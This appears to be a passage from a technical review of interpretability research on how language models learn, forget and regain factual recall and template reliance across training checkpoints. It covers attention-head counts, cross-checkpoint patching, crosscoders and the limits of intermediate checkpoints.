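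### Forty snapshots of OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) followed 160 facts through the training of OLMo-7B. It used 40 snapshots, taken about every 20 billion tokens between 20 billion and 838 billion, and the final model, which had trained on 2.7 trillion. Seven of the ten relations were mostly about places, such as capitals and company headquarters. The other three had people as answers: book authors, company chief executives and film directors.

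Hakimi and colleagues measured how often the first token of the right answer was the model's most likely token (top-1 accuracy) or among its ten most likely (top-10 accuracy). Top-1 accuracy first reached 80% after 104 billion training tokens for the place relations and after 293 billion for the person relations. From about 272 billion tokens, top-10 accuracy for the person relations was much higher than top-1 accuracy. They conclude that the model had found the right candidates fairly early and still had to learn to rank them.

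We would expect this gap if a default answer often outranked the right one, but it would also appear if the model gave a different wrong author for each book. We could tell these cases apart by checking the wrong answers, because only a default would recur across many books.

When a relation has few possible answers, top-10 accuracy is weaker evidence that the model is using the subject. A model could list the same ten popular sports for every athlete and usually include the right one. Books have so many possible authors that a fixed list of ten would rarely include the right one, unless the test covers only a few very famous books.

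To find which components contributed to each prediction, the researchers worked backwards from the output and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They judged that activation patching would take too much compute for 40 snapshots of a model this size. The table shows the number of attention heads in three of their categories at the start and end of the period they studied.

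| Where the head contributes | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the sentence | 94 | 233 |
| To the answers for a relation in general | 8 | 78 |
| To the answers for particular facts | 11 | 99 |

The total number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The increase from 8 to 78 in the second row doesn't show growing template reliance, because the categories record which predictions a head contributes to, not which tokens it reads. A head that reads the subject for every fact in a relation would be in that row too. Both kinds of specialised head already existed at the first snapshot, so the study can't show whether OLMo-7B went through an earlier stage in which it used only the relation.

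Fact-specific heads changed the most. Between 419 billion and 838 billion tokens, Hakimi and colleagues counted 427 switches from inactive to fact-specific and 402 in the opposite direction. Some of these heads may simply have stayed close to the threshold.

Only about a fifth of the heads that were fact-specific in the last snapshot or the final model were fact-specific in both. The researchers regard this as a sign of frequent change, but the two models are 1.9 trillion tokens apart, more than two thirds of the training run. The MLP layers seemed more stable. Many shifted towards the answers for particular relations at around 146 to 167 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%.

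### Relation heads decline as new facts arrive

A study of smaller models found a change that looks more like declining reliance on the template. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on biographies of invented people. At each checkpoint, they looked for a knowledge circuit, a small part of the model that can answer the questions largely on its own. They estimated how much each connection between components affected the answers and kept the most important ones. For GPT-2 small, they kept 8,000 connections. Every circuit had to retain over 70% of the full model's performance.

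In the two GPT-2 models, the circuits at first contained almost no mover heads, which carry information about the subject to the final position. As training continued, mover heads appeared, and relation heads, which use the template to promote answers of the right kind, became a smaller share of the circuit. Both changes occurred mainly in the middle and later layers and then levelled off. The turning point came after seven passes through the data in GPT-2 small and four in GPT-2 medium.

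The new connections seem to matter for recall. Ou and colleagues took sets of connections from different checkpoints and tested each set with the weights of every other checkpoint. In GPT-2 small, the sets from after the turning point eventually performed 54% better on average than those from before it.

The share of relation heads in a circuit can fall because other components join it, even if those heads have as much effect as before. Mover heads may also have appeared because the models learned new facts, rather than because they stopped relying on the template. The models had already had ordinary pretraining, so they may have been able to use names from the start but had no facts about these people to retrieve. Testing each checkpoint with swapped subjects, including real people whom the model already knew, would help distinguish these explanations.

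### Facts learned and forgotten between checkpoints

With *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) made it possible to connect such changes to the training text. They labelled the people, places and other entities mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They then trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on this text and saved about 4,000 checkpoints. For any subject, researchers can look up which training steps included a mention of it and compare the model before and after those steps.

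The researchers tested a 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model's answer went from wrong to right between two checkpoints, and as forgotten if it went from right to wrong. Facts whose subject and answer appeared together more often in the training data were both learned and forgotten more often. The model still forgot 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together over 1,000 times between two checkpoints, and it learned 8% of those whose subject and answer appeared together at most ten times. Frequent facts are probably forgotten more often partly because a model has to know a fact before it can forget it.

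These counts can also include changes unrelated to individual facts. Suppose a model answers London for all 100 people at one checkpoint and Paris for all of them at the next. If 40 were born in London and 30 in Paris, the model would be counted as forgetting 40 birthplaces and learning 30, although it never used a name. This is most likely for relations with a few common answers, such as religion and country, two of the relations that Gottesman and colleagues analysed separately. Measuring answer diversity at the same checkpoints would reveal a change in the default answer.

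Some answers switched between right and wrong several times over six checkpoints spaced 100,000 steps apart. The more often an answer had switched, the more easily it could be changed by a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome" before a question about France's capital. This may be because the right answer and a competitor had nearly equal scores. In the earlier painter example, London led Rome by only 0.1 when the subject's contribution was weak, so a small change in the weights could have reversed their order.

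### Behaviour that disappears and returns

Reliance could also return too briefly for widely spaced checkpoints to catch it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave OLMo3-32B short arithmetic problems in which the example answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3. The model could either solve the next problem or continue the sequence with 4. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Comparing only the first and last of these checkpoints would have missed the drop.

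Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady, so the model hadn't become worse in general. The swings also don't seem to come from noise in individual updates, since one more training step hardly changed the results. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that simple and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data can determine which one the model uses.

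In another test, closer to factual recall, the researchers gave the model around 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure and then asked who it was. For one figure, the model gave the right name about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, but its accuracy on further questions about him, such as his doctor's name, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. A model can therefore keep identifying a person while its ability to retrieve facts about them fluctuates. The researchers didn't test whether the wrong answers were defaults, so this isn't direct evidence that template reliance returned.

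### Moving internal states between checkpoints

A model can retain the information behind its old answers after further training changes those answers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the training problems. The models first learned to give the correct sums even for these problems, then memorised the wrong answers. After that, predictions decoded from the state at an intermediate layer still gave the first digit of the correct sum for about half of these problems. By the next layer, the prediction was almost always the memorised digit.

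This example involves arithmetic, but the same question arises when a model stops giving someone's birthplace, and patching between checkpoints can help answer it. *Weight Patching* (2026) defines cross-model activation patching as giving two models the same prompt and replacing an internal state in one with the corresponding state from the other. If the patched model then behaves like the other model, the transferred state is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

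*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses this method to study a model trained on contradictory biographies. It takes the states from a second model, which started from the same base model but was trained only on consistent biographies. Taking them from prompts about other people would have added differences between those people to the comparison. Comparing checkpoints also keeps the subject and template the same, so any difference in the states comes from the weights.

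Suppose an early checkpoint answers Rome for a painter and a later one answers London. We can copy the states at the painter's name from each checkpoint into the other and see what each one then answers.

| Early checkpoint with the later one's name states | Later checkpoint with the early one's name states | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | London | The later checkpoint still stores the fact but no longer uses it |
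| London | Rome | The later checkpoint has lost the fact but could still use it |
| Rome | Rome | The memory is weaker and the template's preference stronger, and neither change is enough alone |
| London | London | Both changes are large, or the two checkpoints' states are incompatible |

The first row is the clearest sign that reliance has returned.

The replacement has to come after the MLP layers have looked up facts about the name but before attention has moved those facts to the final token. In Agarwal's tests, that move came well past the middle of the network. Replacing the name's states after that would probably have little effect, even if the two checkpoints stored different facts.

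*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar two-way experiment with base models and their fine-tuned versions. The prompts contained a text followed by an instruction, and the experiment moved either the states at the text or those after it from one model to the other. On the study's measure, base OLMo 2 scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned version −0.50. Moving the states at the text made little difference at any layer. Moving the states after the text at layer 14 changed the base model's score to −0.59 and the fine-tuned model's to −0.02, so each model behaved roughly like the other.

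For OLMo 2, then, fine-tuning mainly changed how the model used information from the text, not how it represented the text. In Apertus, by contrast, copying the fine-tuned model's lower-layer states at the text into the base model accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference. So one model's results can't be assumed to hold for another.

A failed replacement is harder to interpret. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how Olmo-3-7B carries digits in addition. A simple classifier could read the carried digit from the model's internal states about equally well at two stages of fine-tuning. But when Dalton replaced states with ones from problems with the opposite carry, the model never produced the expected answer in 64 tests. The replacement may have been in the wrong place, or the information may have been spread over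 many states. The result also shows that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a classifier can read from its states.

A useful control for facts is to move states between the checkpoints on prompts that both answer correctly. If this changes their answers, the states are probably incompatible, and we can't draw conclusions about memory from the last row of the table.

### Comparing features with a crosscoder

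Patching can locate a difference between checkpoints, but it doesn't show what the difference is. A crosscoder addresses this by describing the internal states of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. A feature is a direction in the internal state that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns.

The researcher runs the checkpoints on the same text. If x_c is the state of checkpoint c, the crosscoder calculates

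f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.

The first line combines the states into a list of feature strengths, f, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second line uses these strengths to reconstruct each checkpoint's state. Training adjusts the matrices E_c and D_c to make the reconstructions accurate while keeping most features inactive. A feature with a large column in one checkpoint's D_c and a near-zero column in another's is present mainly in the first checkpoint.

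A feature can be present without affecting the answer, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) introduced a score called RelIE to compare a feature's effect across checkpoints. The effect is an estimate of how much removing the feature would change the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. With two checkpoints, RelIE is the size of the effect in the second divided by the sum of the sizes in both. If removing a feature reduces Rome's advantage over London by 2.0 in the early checkpoint and 0.5 in the later one, RelIE is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2, so the feature matters mostly in the early checkpoint.

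They applied this to grammar tests in which a model must choose the verb form that agrees with a noun. For Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. One feature for the word "woman" had 55% of its total effect at the first checkpoint, 10% at the second and 34% at the third, so a feature can regain some importance after losing it. A broader feature for plural nouns that describe people had almost no effect at the first checkpoint and was most important at the second. New features kept appearing after accuracy stopped improving.

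For birthplaces, the method might find one feature that makes London a more likely answer for every subject, and others that make the right city more likely for particular people. If the model began relying on the template again, the London feature should keep its effect while the others weaken. This is untested, and it could fail for obscure people because Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens with about 16,000 features, which may leave no separate feature for someone who is rarely mentioned.

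RelIE also ignores the direction of an effect. A feature that supports Rome at one checkpoint and opposes it equally strongly at another scores 0.5, the same as a feature that hasn't changed. The original effects therefore need checking alongside the score.

### Why intermediate checkpoints can mislead

An intermediate checkpoint differs from a model that has finished a shorter training run, because developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, towards the end of training. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared 1-billion-parameter models from complete runs of 20 billion or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints from the same points in a 160-billion-token run. They tested each model on general benchmarks, then fine-tuned it on the same 100,000 maths examples and tested it on easy maths problems.

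| Model | General benchmarks | Maths problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion tokens, intermediate checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion tokens, intermediate checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% |

The two kinds of model were nearly equal before fine-tuning but differed considerably afterwards. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the learning rate, which was still high at the intermediate checkpoints. They didn't test factual recall, but weak recall at such a checkpoint might also improve when the learning rate falls.

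Gottesman and colleagues found that their model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest, and concluded that learning doesn't follow the learning-rate schedule. But if smaller updates help a model settle on its answers, we would expect a late increase. A possible control is to continue training briefly from each checkpoint while lowering the learning rate, then compare the resulting models. The extra training could itself change how much they rely on templates, so it would be best to report results both with and without it.

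A single training run can also be misleading. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs of five small Pythia models, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. Runs of the same size mostly had similar accuracy, but they agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten runs of the largest model were outliers, with sudden spikes in their loss. If information about one person's birthplace disappears at a particular checkpoint, the same may not happen in another run. A change in subject information averaged over many people should be more reliable, though only repeated runs can confirm it.

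The broad order of learning may be more consistent across models than the individual answers. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 simple tasks, including naming capitals, in nine models from four families. The order in which the models learned the tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. The order was this consistent only when a task counted as learned at a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, and not when the threshold was a fraction of each model's best score. Studies that compare when template reliance fades in different models should therefore also try a fixed threshold, such as 0.5 nats of subject information on the same list of people.
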